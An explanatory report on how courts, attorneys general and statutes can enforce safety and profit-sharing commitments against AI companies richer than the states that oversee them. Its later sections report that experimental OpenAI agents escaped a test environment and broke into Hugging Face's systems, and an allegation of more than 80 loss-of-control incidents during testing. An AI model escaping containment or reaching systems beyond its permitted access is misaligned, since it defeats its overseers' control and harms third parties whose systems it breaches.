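# Enforcing binding commitments against firms richer than the states that oversee them

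## What it means for a firm to be richer than its overseer

A binding commitment is a promise that a court or an arbitral tribunal (a panel of private judges whom the parties appoint) will order the promisor to keep or to pay for breaking. Companies routinely make such promises in supply contracts, in settlements of lawsuits, and in undertakings to governments in return for approvals. Most never need enforcing, because keeping them is less trouble than a dispute. Enforcement matters when a company regrets its promise. Someone must then sue, win, and get the company to obey or pay, and the law largely rests on the assumption that the public authority behind the judgment is stronger than the company resisting it.

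AI companies have made that assumption look shakier. Some have commitments on safety, control and profit sharing that would matter most if the companies became far richer. OpenAI changed its corporate structure in October 2025 only after the attorneys general of California and Delaware had reviewed the plan. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) lists what California obtained: OpenAI must use its charitable assets for their intended purpose, give safety priority, and stay in the state. In Delaware, where OpenAI's parent nonprofit is incorporated, Attorney General Kathy Jennings reviewed the plan for more than a year before issuing a "Statement of No Objection", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

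Both officials are overseers, meaning any state, regulator or attorney general with legal power to enforce a firm's obligations. A counterparty is the other side of a contract or settlement, to whom the firm owes the promise. Delaware has about a million inhabitants and an operating budget of roughly $6.6 billion a year. Anthropic, OpenAI's rival and also a Delaware company, took in about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026). That source is a digest of press reports on the prospectus Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public. So in one sense the firm is plainly richer than the state, though it is less clear which sense matters.

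### Comparing like with like

The most popular comparison, a firm's market value against a country's annual output, is also the worst. The market value of Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that AI runs on, passed $5.5 trillion in May 2026. 24/7 Wall St. pointed out in *Nvidia Hits $5.5 Trillion* (2026) that this exceeded the annual output of every country except the United States and China. Barchart, a financial news site, called a similar headline comparison between Nvidia and India both true and misleading.

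Comparing a firm's market value with a country's gross domestic product (GDP) is misleading because GDP is a flow, the value of what a country produces in one year, while market value is a stock. Market value is the share price times the number of shares, or what investors would pay today for all the profits they expect the firm ever to make. This is like setting the price of a house against a neighbour's salary. The equivalent of Nvidia's $5.5 trillion would be the price of a country's entire future income, which nobody quotes.

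A firm's revenue can fairly be compared with a government's, since both measure money taken in over a year. Alphabet, Google's parent, had revenue of $127.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). At that pace it takes in about $510 billion a year, while all levels of government in Sweden collect roughly $300 billion. The US federal government collects a little over $5 trillion, about ten times as much as Alphabet.

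The company figure comparable to GDP is value added, which is what a producer adds to the materials and services it buys from others. Sales count some output twice, because a carmaker's sales include the value of steel that the steelmaker has already counted. Anti-globalisation campaigners used to say that 51 of the world's 100 biggest economies were corporations, a figure that came from comparing sales with GDP. *Are Transnationals Bigger Than Countries?* (2002), from UNCTAD, the United Nations trade and development body, estimated a firm's value added as salaries and benefits, plus depreciation and amortisation, plus pre-tax income, and found that 29 of the top 100 economies were companies. The largest, Exxon, added $63 billion in 2000 and ranked 45th, about level with Chile. *Are multinationals really bigger than nations?* (de Grauwe and Camerman, 2003) made the same correction and found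 multinationals "surprisingly small" next to many states. It counted 37 companies in the top 100 and only two in the top 50, according to the economist John Quiggin's *Factoid watch* (2003).

By the same calculation, Nvidia's value added is probably between $310 billion and $350 billion a year at its current pace, and Chile's GDP is about $350 billion. Nvidia reported operating income of $77.5 billion for the quarter that ended in October 2026, which is a floor for its value added, and all its operating expenses, including salaries, were another $9.2 billion. By this measure, Nvidia, the most valuable company of 2026, ranks roughly where Exxon did in 2000.

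Firms look smaller beside states when they are measured by value added, which is comparable to GDP, instead of sales. That is only partly reassuring, because Nvidia's operating income more than doubled in a year and no country's GDP grows that fast. Switching measures also makes less difference than it used to. Quiggin noted that value added was only about 25 per cent of sales at big companies like General Motors, so the switch shrank them by three quarters. At Nvidia value added is at least two thirds of sales, so the switch shrinks it by a third at most.

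The comparison that bears most directly on a lawsuit is between the money a firm can spend on it and the budget of the agency on the other side. The US Federal Trade Commission, which polices competition and consumer protection for the whole country, had a budget of about $425 million for fiscal 2024. Alphabet earns that much in operating income in about a day, and Nvidia in about half a day. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand. That is some 300 times the commission's budget. Among companies that are not banks, only Google and Berkshire Hathaway held more cash at the end of June, according to *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026).

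A firm with more cash than its overseer may not be free to spend all of it. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at about $800 billion, six times its cash. An agency's small budget also doesn't mean that the state is poor. The commission's budget is less than a hundredth of one per cent of federal revenue, and Congress could multiply it by ten without much strain. When an agency cannot afford a case, it is usually because a legislature chose to limit its budget.

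### Small states, regional overseers and windfall firms

"Richer than its overseer" can describe at least three situations, and they call for different worries.

A firm is richer than its overseer when its value added exceeds the whole economy of the state that tries to regulate it. UNCTAD's list for 2000 already put the cigarette maker Philip Morris on a par with Tunisia, Slovakia and Guatemala. A small state has the same legal powers as a large one, but it may have few specialist lawyers, it may badly need the company's investment, and the company may sue it.

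Investor-state arbitration lets a foreign investor sue a state before private arbitrators. It rests on treaties in which two governments each promise to treat the other's investors fairly and not to take their property without compensation. An investor who thinks the host state has broken that promise can generally bypass the state's own courts and go to a tribunal, normally of three arbitrators. If the investor wins, the tribunal awards money, and courts in more than 150 countries have treaty duties to recognise such awards. Investors bring nearly all the cases, so the procedure does little to help a state enforce a firm's commitments. It can also make regulation expensive to defend, as it did when Philip Morris International brought a claim against Uruguay over cigarette packaging.

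Delaware's oversight of OpenAI is a different case, because a regional government is overseeing a national firm. OpenAI is large compared with Delaware but not with the United States, or even with California, whose economy produces about $4 trillion a year. Delaware's power over OpenAI comes from its corporate and charity law, which doesn't depend on the state's wealth. The state's budget limits how many cases the attorney general can run and for how long, but not her right to bring them. A year after approving the restructuring, her department served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI following a hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models (Baker 2026, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*). Regional overseers can also pool their staff. In June 2026 a coalition of 42 attorneys general was investigating OpenAI over user safety, data practices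 and child protection (Stan 2026, *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*).

The remaining situation, an AI firm whose yearly profits match the output of a large economy, is still hypothetical. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019), written at Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, suggests that AI firms promise now, while such profits are a remote prospect and the promise costs little, to donate part of any profits so large that only an economically transformative breakthrough in AI could produce them. The obligation works like income tax, with brackets set as percentages of gross world product, the sum of all countries' output. A firm owes nothing on profits up to 0.1% of gross world product, 1% on the part between 0.1% and 1%, 20% on the part between 1% and 10%, and 50% on anything above that.

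"The Windfall Clause" gives the example of a firm that earns $5 trillion in profit in 2060, when world product is $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars). The firm owes nothing on the first $268 billion, 1% on the next $2.41 trillion ($24 billion), and 20% on the remaining $2.32 trillion ($464 billion). The total is $488 billion, a little under a tenth of its profit. Its profit would be about 1.9% of world output, roughly the share that Canada or Brazil produces today.

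Nvidia already earns enough to reach the lowest bracket. World output is about $120 trillion a year, so the 0.1% threshold is about $120 billion in annual profit, and Nvidia's net income over its last two quarters was $125 billion. Had Nvidia signed such a clause, it would owe roughly $1.4 billion a year at its latest pace. The 20% bracket would start at about $1.2 trillion in annual profit, more than four times what Nvidia earns at that pace.

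A firm that reached the upper brackets would differ in kind from Philip Morris or OpenAI, because its overseer might not have a much larger state behind it. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, a game-theoretic study of the proposal, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) mention that the winner of the AI race might gain the power to disrupt legal proceedings. O'Keefe and colleagues themselves concede that the clause alone probably cannot stop a firm that sets out to flout it.

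### What money does not buy

Even a poor state has powers that no company can purchase outright. It decides who may do business in its territory, issues and withdraws licences, and has police and bailiffs. It can also tax, so it can take a share of a windfall whether or not the firm promised one, although only from profits within its reach. O'Keefe and colleagues count it as an advantage of their clause that donations could cross borders when most taxes do not. The nearest thing to a counterexample is the East India Company, which kept its own army and governed much of India. It held those powers by charter from Britain, and Parliament transferred them to the Crown in 1858.

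The routine use of such powers is undramatic. In August, the Alabama Attorney General (2026) ordered OpenAI to appear and produce documents about the July intrusion at Hugging Face, under a section of the state's consumer-protection code. The order defines "OpenAI" to include its foundation, subsidiaries, officers and employees. Alabama could issue it without being richer than OpenAI because it had a statute and OpenAI had customers in the state.

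A firm's wealth also always falls under some state's law. Data centres stand on land and draw power from a grid that some government regulates, and cash sits in licensed banks. Even Nvidia's $5.5 trillion in shares has value because courts protect the owners. This is probably the best reason to doubt that a company could outgrow enforcement, but it applies to states collectively. Each state can reach only what lies inside or passes through its borders, so a firm with little property in Uruguay or Delaware has little to lose there, and a state that could act may prefer not to.

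### From promise to payment

Enforcing a binding commitment requires, in order, an obligation, a claimant, a forum, a judgment, compliance and collection. If any one of these fails, the firm can escape. Suppose the firm in the 2060 example has signed a Windfall Clause and does not pay the $488 billion it owes.

The commitment must first contain an obligation that a court can recognize as a duty and measure. A share of profits is hard to measure because profit can be calculated in several ways, and a firm that wants to owe less will argue for the smallest figure. Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but Tsai's digest shows that $72.4 billion of it was an accounting adjustment for the sharp rise in the company's valuation. The operating loss was $693 million, and by the company's own adjusted figures it made a profit of $1.6 billion. Alphabet's operating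 income rose 30% in the third quarter while its net income fell 24%, mostly because its shareholdings had lost value.

Someone must have the legal right to sue. If the firm promised its money to humanity, it is not obvious that any particular person could sue for it, so the clause would need to name a claimant, such as a foundation or a state. The claimant also needs a court or tribunal with authority over the firm, and a judgment that comes while it is still worth having. A large legal budget is most obviously useful to the firm at this last stage, because it can pay for years of motions and appeals out of the interest on what it owes.

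After a judgment, the firm still has to do what the court ordered. Compliance is easy to check for a payment but much harder for a duty to give safety priority, since a firm can set up a safety committee and ignore it. If the firm will not pay, the last step is collection, in which officials must find property within the court's reach and take it. This can be the easiest of the six steps when the company has data centres and bank accounts in the same country as the court, but if it keeps its assets elsewhere, the claimant has to persuade the courts of another state to seize them.

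## How a pledge becomes an obligation, and who can sue on it

Whether a court will treat a pledge as a duty depends largely on the form in which the company made it. If a chief executive promises in an interview that the company will never release a model its safety staff have rejected, and the company then releases one, nobody can sue over the broken promise alone. If the company had made the same promise in a contract, the other party could sue. The table lists six forms in order of legal force under American law, but the order is rough because a well-drafted contract can constrain a company more than a statute with a trivial fine.

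| Form of the promise | What makes it binding | Who can enforce it | How the company can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public statement | Nothing | Nobody | By publishing a new one |
| Public statement that misleads people | Consumer-protection law | Attorneys general, the Federal Trade Commission, some private plaintiffs | By correcting it, though liability for the past remains |
| Contract | An exchange of promises | The counterparty, and sometimes a third person whom the parties meant to benefit | With the counterparty's consent |
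| Signed undertaking to an attorney general | Contract law, backed by the attorney general's other powers | The attorney general | With the attorney general's consent |
| Consent decree | A judge's order | The party that obtained it, before the same court | With the court's permission |
| Statute | Legislation | Whoever the statute names | By persuading the legislature, or by rewriting whatever the statute lets it write |

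### Promises to the public

In July 2023 the White House persuaded seven AI companies to make eight voluntary commitments, and nine more companies signed later. They promised, among other things, to test models for dangerous abilities, report publicly on what their models can and cannot do, and protect model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. A thief with the weights would have most of what they need to run a copy. The commitments carried no penalty for breaking them, and nobody had the job of checking whether the companies kept them.

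Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the White House text. They then looked for public documents in which each of the 16 companies showed that it had done what each indicator described. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs, using evidence up to the end of 2024.

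The companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple, the last to sign, scored 13%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. Wang and colleagues give the average for that commitment as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but only 17% fits the company scores they list.

These scores measure disclosure rather than conduct. A company that guards its weights well but publishes nothing about it gets a zero, and several companies got full marks for watermarking images and sound because they make neither. A score of 53% therefore means that an outsider could find no public proof either way for nearly half of the indicators, not that companies broke half their promises. The study's two scorers also initially disagreed on about a quarter of the pairs, partly because the wording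 was so loose, and a lawyer might learn more from that than from the scores. If two careful readers with the same documents can't agree whether a company "empowers" its safety team, a judge would have the same trouble, and judges usually decline to enforce a promise when they can't tell what it requires.

A company can also rewrite a public promise on its own. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is its policy for testing whether its models could help to cause severe harm. The December 2023 version allowed OpenAI to release only models whose risk it rated "medium" or lower with safeguards in place. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change and to check that the change did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. Nobody outside the company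 had to agree to the new version, and nobody outside could have challenged it.

There is a reasonable case for that clause, since one company's restraint may achieve little once a competitor has released something equally dangerous. But it makes the promise weakest in a close race between developers, when outsiders would most want to rely on it.

### When a broken promise counts as deception

A company's public promises aren't contracts, because the public gives nothing in return for them, but they may be evidence that the company misled people. California's Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the Federal Trade Commission enforces a similar federal ban on deceptive practices. If a company tells customers that it watches its experiments closely and it doesn't, the state can sue over the false statement.

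Deception law, however, requires a company to stop misleading people, not to keep its promise, so the company can comply by promising less. Statements about the future are even harder to challenge, because a company that sincerely meant to do something and later changed its mind has not lied. The plaintiff usually has to show that the company never intended to keep its word, or that it kept repeating the promise after abandoning it. This gives companies a reason to be vague. The White House commitment in which companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams" would be hard to prove false.

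Deception law can nonetheless be expensive for a company, because a court can find a very large number of violations. California's maximum civil penalty is $2,500 per violation. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a state appeal court upheld $302 million in penalties for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The trial judge had counted hundreds of thousands of misleading communications and set the penalty at $1,250 for each.

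### Contracts, and the people they are meant to help

A contract binds because each side gives something in exchange for the other's promise. The company can't revise it alone, and the counterparty can sue if the company breaks it. But promises about safety or shared profits are supposed to help people who rarely sign the contract.

A person who did not sign a contract can sometimes enforce it as a third-party beneficiary, meaning someone the parties made the contract to benefit. In California, the claimant must show that they would gain from the contract, that benefiting people like them was a motivating purpose of it, and that letting them sue fits what the parties wanted and reasonably expected.

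Courts apply this test strictly when one of the parties is a government, since nearly every government contract is meant to benefit the public somehow. In *Martinez v. Socoma Companies* (1974), several companies had taken federal money in return for promises to train and employ residents of a poor area of Los Angeles. When the companies failed to provide the jobs, residents who would have had them sued. The California Supreme Court held that the residents could not sue, because the contracts did not show an intention to make the companies answerable to them directly. The government could have sued, but it did not have to.

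A Windfall Clause could probably pass this test with one sentence stating that the claimant it names may sue. Without that sentence, the company's counterparty might be the only party able to sue.

### OpenAI's memorandum with California

In October 2025, OpenAI restructured so that a nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must also pursue a stated public purpose. State attorneys general supervise charities and can sue to protect charitable assets, so California's could have tried to block the change. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) records what OpenAI promised in exchange for his not objecting.

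The memorandum looks like a contract. It has the words "It is therefore agreed", a signature for each side, and something given by each. But it calls OpenAI's promises "Representations", and a company lawyer might one day use that label to argue that they aren't promises. In contract law a representation is normally a statement of fact, for which the remedy is often to undo the deal, whereas a court can order a party to perform a promise. Most of the clauses state what OpenAI "will" do, so a court would probably read them as promises, but clearer drafting would have prevented the argument.

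The only parties are the Attorney General and the nonprofit. The for-profit company, which builds the models and earns the money, is not a party, even though many of the clauses describe what it will do. If the company failed to publish the annual report on its mission that paragraph 17 calls for, the most natural contract claim would be against the nonprofit for not making it publish one.

Under paragraph 2, the nonprofit appoints the for-profit company's directors and can remove them. Under paragraph 7, the company needs the nonprofit's written approval to change its stated mission or sell its main assets. These powers last only as long as the nonprofit keeps a special class of shares, Class N, which its own board may decide to give up. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by lawyers, advocates and a former OpenAI employee who had campaigned against the original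 plan, points out that the company's certificate of incorporation also lets other shareholders dismiss directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. They could use that power against directors who seem too attached to the mission.

On safety, the for-profit company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards, "up to and including halting the release of models", even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The committee's chair may not sit on the for-profit board. These powers are unusual for a charity overseeing a company of this size. Not For Private Gain called the approval right the most important improvement on OpenAI's first proposal.

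But the committee has no duty to use its power to halt releases. If it approved a dangerous model, OpenAI would not have broken paragraph 11, which requires only that the committee have that power. The Attorney General would have to argue that the committee's members had breached their duties as directors of a charity, and courts are generally slow to second-guess directors who can show that they considered the matter. Part of the committee's authority also rests on a September 2024 board document that OpenAI has not published, so it is hard for outsiders to tell whether the committee has used its powers or let them lapse.

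Paragraph 19 requires the nonprofit to give the Attorney General at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control of the company, a change in its mission, a material cut in the rights of the Class N shares, or a move of either headquarters out of California. The clause gives him no veto. If he objects, he has three weeks to persuade OpenAI or find grounds to ask a judge to block the change. The 21 days start only when the notice is complete, so OpenAI can't use them up by sending a vague letter.

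The memorandum's next paragraph slightly offsets the mismatch between the budgets of companies and their overseers. The Attorney General may hire outside experts to review a transaction he has had notice of, and the nonprofit must pay his reasonable direct costs. A state that would struggle to pay for investment bankers can therefore hire them at OpenAI's expense. The clause covers only those reviews, so if the Attorney General sues OpenAI for breaking the memorandum, he pays for the lawsuit from his own budget.

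Under paragraph 24, both sides accept the jurisdiction of the Superior Court in San Francisco, which prevents OpenAI from using a common tactic of delaying a case for a few years by disputing jurisdiction. The memorandum has no end date, and neither side can terminate it without the other's written consent. OpenAI therefore cannot end it alone, but a later attorney general could agree to release the company.

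The parties did not agree on a penalty for a breach. If OpenAI breaks a clause, the Attorney General can ask for damages, but it is hard to put a dollar figure on what the people of California lose when a company skips a meeting. He would more likely ask for specific performance, a court order to do what was promised. A court could enforce the concrete clauses quite well this way, such as the notices, the appointments and the quarterly meetings with senior executives. A judge would find it much harder to enforce paragraph 12, under which OpenAI will "continue to undertake measures to mitigate risks to teens and others".

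The Attorney General also has an option outside ordinary contract law. He agreed not to object on condition that OpenAI had given him accurate information and left out nothing material to his review. If OpenAI turned out not to have done so, he could argue that his consent had lapsed and challenge the restructuring itself. Unwinding a corporate structure years later, after outside investors have bought in, would be so disruptive that a judge might well refuse, but OpenAI has reason to take the threat seriously.

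Delaware attached much the same conditions to its own Statement of No Objection: nonprofit control, an unchanged mission, safety decisions based only on the mission, a committee that can halt releases, a second director who sits only on the nonprofit's board, and advance notice of significant changes in governance. The nonprofit also gets access to the company's research, models and staff. According to the Delaware Department of Justice, the Attorney General represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries under Delaware law, and OpenAI's mission makes those beneficiaries "all of humanity". For this one company, then, an official elected by Delaware's voters can sue on humanity's behalf.

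Not For Private Gain found a gap in both states' terms. The terms require the company to publish the 2018 OpenAI Charter as the principles by which it will carry out its mission. In the Charter, OpenAI promised that if a safety-minded rival came close to building artificial general intelligence first, it would stop competing with that rival and start helping it. The group argues that this promise would have to be in the company's certificate of incorporation to be legally binding, and it isn't.

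### Consent decrees and statutes

No judge signed the memorandum, so if OpenAI broke it, California would have to start a new lawsuit and prove both the agreement and the breach. A consent decree, which is a settlement that a judge adopts as a court order, spares the state much of that work, because the state can return to the same court, show that the company disobeyed, and ask the judge to hold it in contempt. The company and a friendly official also cannot quietly drop a decree's terms between themselves, because only the court can change them. In *Rufo v. Inmates of Suffolk County Jail* (1992), the US Supreme Court held that a party who wants a decree changed must show a significant change in the facts or the law. California could have asked for a consent decree by filing a complaint and the settlement together, as governments often do.

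A statute applies to a company whether or not it agreed to anything. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect at the start of 2026, is a hybrid because it turns a company's voluntary policy into a legal duty. Its heaviest requirements apply to "large frontier developers", companies that have used more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

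The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires such a company to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The company must explain, for example, how it decides that a model is dangerous, what safeguards follow, and how it guards against a model that evades control inside the company. The legislature chose the topics and left the content to the company. Once the company publishes its framework, breaking it violates state law. A materially false statement about following the framework also violates the law, unless the company made it in good faith and on reasonable grounds.

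The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, scaled to severity, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, amendments to the bill cut the maximum from $10 million. At its third-quarter 2026 revenue, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes.

The company also controls the content of its framework. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but it needs nobody's approval. It can therefore lawfully weaken an inconvenient rule, provided that it does so before breaking the rule and gives a reason afterwards. The law does make the change public and require somebody to sign off on the explanation, which is more than the White House commitments did.

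The first serious test of SB 53 came from outside the government. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law at least three times. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in May OpenAI published the framework that the law requires. In it, OpenAI committed to rating each new model from one to three in four categories of risk: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. According to the report, it then released a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra without publishing a rating in any category.

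OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance. It said it had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach, and that the newer document explains how its practices correspond to legal requirements. The Midas Project answers that the older framework has no assessment for loss of control. On the published facts, the allegation looks strong for that category and more arguable for cyber offence, where OpenAI published a rating on a different scale. OpenAI could also argue that it assigned the tiers and had no duty to publish them, but the law requires a summary of the assessments made under the framework and their results, which weakens that defence.

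Even a complete win for the state would cost OpenAI little. The maximum penalty would be $3 million if a court counted one violation per release, or $12 million if it counted each missing category separately. A ruling that a company has to do what its framework describes would be more valuable.

By then OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, was asking California for stronger rules in a letter it sent in August (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

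### The first year of the OpenAI undertakings

The *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a scorecard critics produced for the memorandum's anniversary, concludes that on control of the company OpenAI met the minimum requirement but missed the intent. The memorandum gave the nonprofit a year to have a second director who does not also sit on the for-profit board. The nonprofit appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, on 9 September, about six weeks before the deadline. It now has two such directors out of 11. The other nine, including two finance executives who joined in July, sit on both boards, so most of the people who are supposed to check the company on the charity's behalf also run it.

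The critics are harsher on safety. They note that OpenAI removed explicit references to safety from its mission statement during the restructuring and dissolved four safety teams over roughly two years. They also write that the memorandum requires the nonprofit to staff and resource its safety committee properly, but it contains no such clause. Paragraph 13 entitles the nonprofit to use the company's staff and resources, free of charge, when it reasonably needs them, but nothing obliges it to ask for them. Much of what the critics object to is therefore probably not a breach.

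The official inquiries began in the summer, after experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment in July and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Alabama and Delaware demanded documents, as the previous section described. *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) announced California's subpoena at the end of September, and on 14 October the Federal Trade Commission sent civil investigative demands to OpenAI and Anthropic.

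California sued on 16 November. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names both the nonprofit and the for-profit company. Its first page cites the Unfair Competition Law and the law of public nuisance, but not SB 53 or the memorandum. Public nuisance law lets the state act against conduct that interferes with rights shared by a whole community, and California has used it before against makers of lead paint.

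A prosecutor has good reason to choose those laws. The memorandum has no penalty, and its safety clauses mostly confer powers on a committee. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million a violation. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, under the Unfair Competition Law, the state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant, restitution, the surrender of profits from the alleged violations, and court orders to change OpenAI's practices. To reach $1 billion in penalties from one defendant, the state would need to prove 400,000 violations. That is a large number, but a company with hundreds of millions of users can mislead many people at once.

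OpenAI's public promises serve as evidence here. The state alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested models in secure environments under robust monitoring, but failed to follow its own internal policies and missed signs that its agents had already escaped. Xinhua also reports an allegation that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had disclosed 27 to the public. If the state proves this, it won't matter that nobody could have enforced OpenAI's safety statements as promises.

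The complaint also shows how a company can resist an overseer before any trial. California alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with published material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen communications. The memorandum requires OpenAI to give the office "timely information about its operations", but it does so in the context of agreeing agendas for regular meetings. It has no clause on how OpenAI should respond to an investigation.

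OpenAI disputes the allegations. Its spokesman Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the suit seems to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He said the company had published technical and independent reports on the incident, strengthened its safeguards, and engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office. The case has only just begun, and no court has ruled on the allegations or OpenAI's replies.

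### Who may sue, and until when: *Musk v. OpenAI*

Elon Musk had already tried, as a private person, to hold OpenAI to its founding purpose. He co-founded OpenAI in 2015, gave it tens of millions of dollars, and sued in 2024, arguing that it had betrayed its nonprofit mission by becoming a commercial business. Tabios (2026), in *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, puts the claim at $150 billion. Musk had no single signed contract that set out the promise. His main claim at trial was breach of charitable trust, which rests on the principle that money given for a particular charitable purpose must go to that purpose.

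Such a claim raises the question of standing, which is a person's right to bring a particular case. For charities, the attorney general traditionally sues, because the beneficiaries are too numerous or too loosely defined to do it themselves. A donor usually has no more right to sue than a stranger, unless he reserved that right when he made the gift. This rule protects charities from lawsuits by disappointed supporters, but it also means that if the attorney general does nothing, often nobody else can act. Many courts have become more willing to hear donors who gave for a specific purpose, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers let Musk's claim go to trial in Oakland, California.

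It failed there in May 2026 for another reason. After three weeks of testimony, the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that they found he had missed a three-year limit and did not rule on the merits. The verdict form asked whether the claims for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment were out of time, according to Exlitem's *Jury rejects tech trust lawsuit over time limits*. The jurors answered yes to both, so the form told them to skip the questions about fault. They never reached the claim that Microsoft had helped OpenAI break the trust, or OpenAI's defence that Musk had behaved badly himself, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*.

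The jury was only advisory, so the decision belonged to the judge. She accepted the verdict the same day, saying that substantial evidence supported it (Michigan Public, 2026), and dismissed the claims as untimely. The case therefore did not decide whether OpenAI had broken a promise to its donors. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, but the judge suggested that an appeal might be difficult. Appeal courts tend to defer to trial courts on questions of fact, such as when a person should have realised that something was wrong.

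Statutes of limitations set time limits on lawsuits because memories fade and people need to be able to treat old disputes as finished. The clock generally starts when the claimant knew, or should have known, of the breach. In August 2024 Musk filed the case that later went to trial, so with a three-year limit he had to show that he could not reasonably have discovered the breach before August 2021. By then OpenAI had had a for-profit arm and a billion-dollar investment from Microsoft for two years, but Musk maintained that the real betrayal came later.

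Timing a lawsuit is a serious problem when the promise concerns what a company will do once it is very rich. Companies usually abandon a mission gradually. They create a subsidiary, then take an investor, then raise a cap on profits, and each step looks like a defensible adjustment. Someone who sues after the first step will hear that nothing has really happened yet, while someone who waits until the breach is undeniable may hear, as Musk did, that it was visible years ago.

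Attorneys general have more time. California law gives its attorney general ten years to sue over a charitable trust, and anyone suing under the Unfair Competition Law has four. The regular meetings under the OpenAI memorandum should help the office spot a breach early, but they also make it harder for the office to argue later that it didn't know about one. One solution is to have the company certify every year that it has kept each promise, because a false certificate is a new wrong with a clear date.

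Four nonprofits are now trying a legal claim that doesn't depend on being a donor or a party to an agreement. On 12 November 2026, in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), they asked the San Francisco court for an injunction against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies. The other plaintiffs are Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI.

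Standing is likely to be the first dispute. Since 2004 private plaintiffs have been able to sue under the Unfair Competition Law only if they lost money or property because of the conduct they complain of. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023) the California Supreme Court held that the staff time and money an organisation spends responding to a threat to its mission can count as such a loss, unless the spending was merely to prepare the lawsuit. The groups will need to show spending of that kind before a judge considers whether the companies' conduct is unfair. The Attorney General, who filed his own case against OpenAI in the same court four days later, doesn't have to show any loss.

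## Whether breaking the promise pays

A company that regrets a promise can treat a lawsuit as a price. It gains by breaking the promise when

p·D + L + R < C

Here C is the cost of keeping the promise, D is the sum the company would owe if it lost in court, and p is the chance that it ends up paying that sum. L is the legal cost of resisting, and R is the reputation and business the company loses by breaking the promise.

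Suppose a company owes $20 billion under a profit-sharing contract. If it defaults and loses in court, the judge will order it to pay the same $20 billion, so C and D are equal. If it has an even chance of never paying, spends $1 billion on lawyers and loses no business, breach costs it 0.5 × 20 + 1 = $11 billion on average, $9 billion less than paying the debt. To remove that gain, D would have to rise to $38 billion (1.9 times the debt), p to 95%, or the expected loss of business to $9 billion.

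A 50% chance of paying is plausible even for a company that plainly owes the money, because p covers all six steps from promise to payment. If each step had a 90% chance of holding, independently of the others, all six would hold only 53% of the time. A counterparty that expects to collect $10 billion on average and to spend $200 million doing so should accept any offer above $9.8 billion, and the company should be willing to pay up to $11 billion. The two sides will probably settle for about half the debt, and there will be no judgment showing that anyone broke a promise.

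The company's wealth affects the decision indirectly, though it is not a term in the inequality. A company that a $20 billion judgment would bankrupt may keep its promise out of caution, while a very rich one can afford to take the risk if breaking the promise pays on average. Wealth can also raise C, because a share of profits grows with the profits while a fixed penalty does not.

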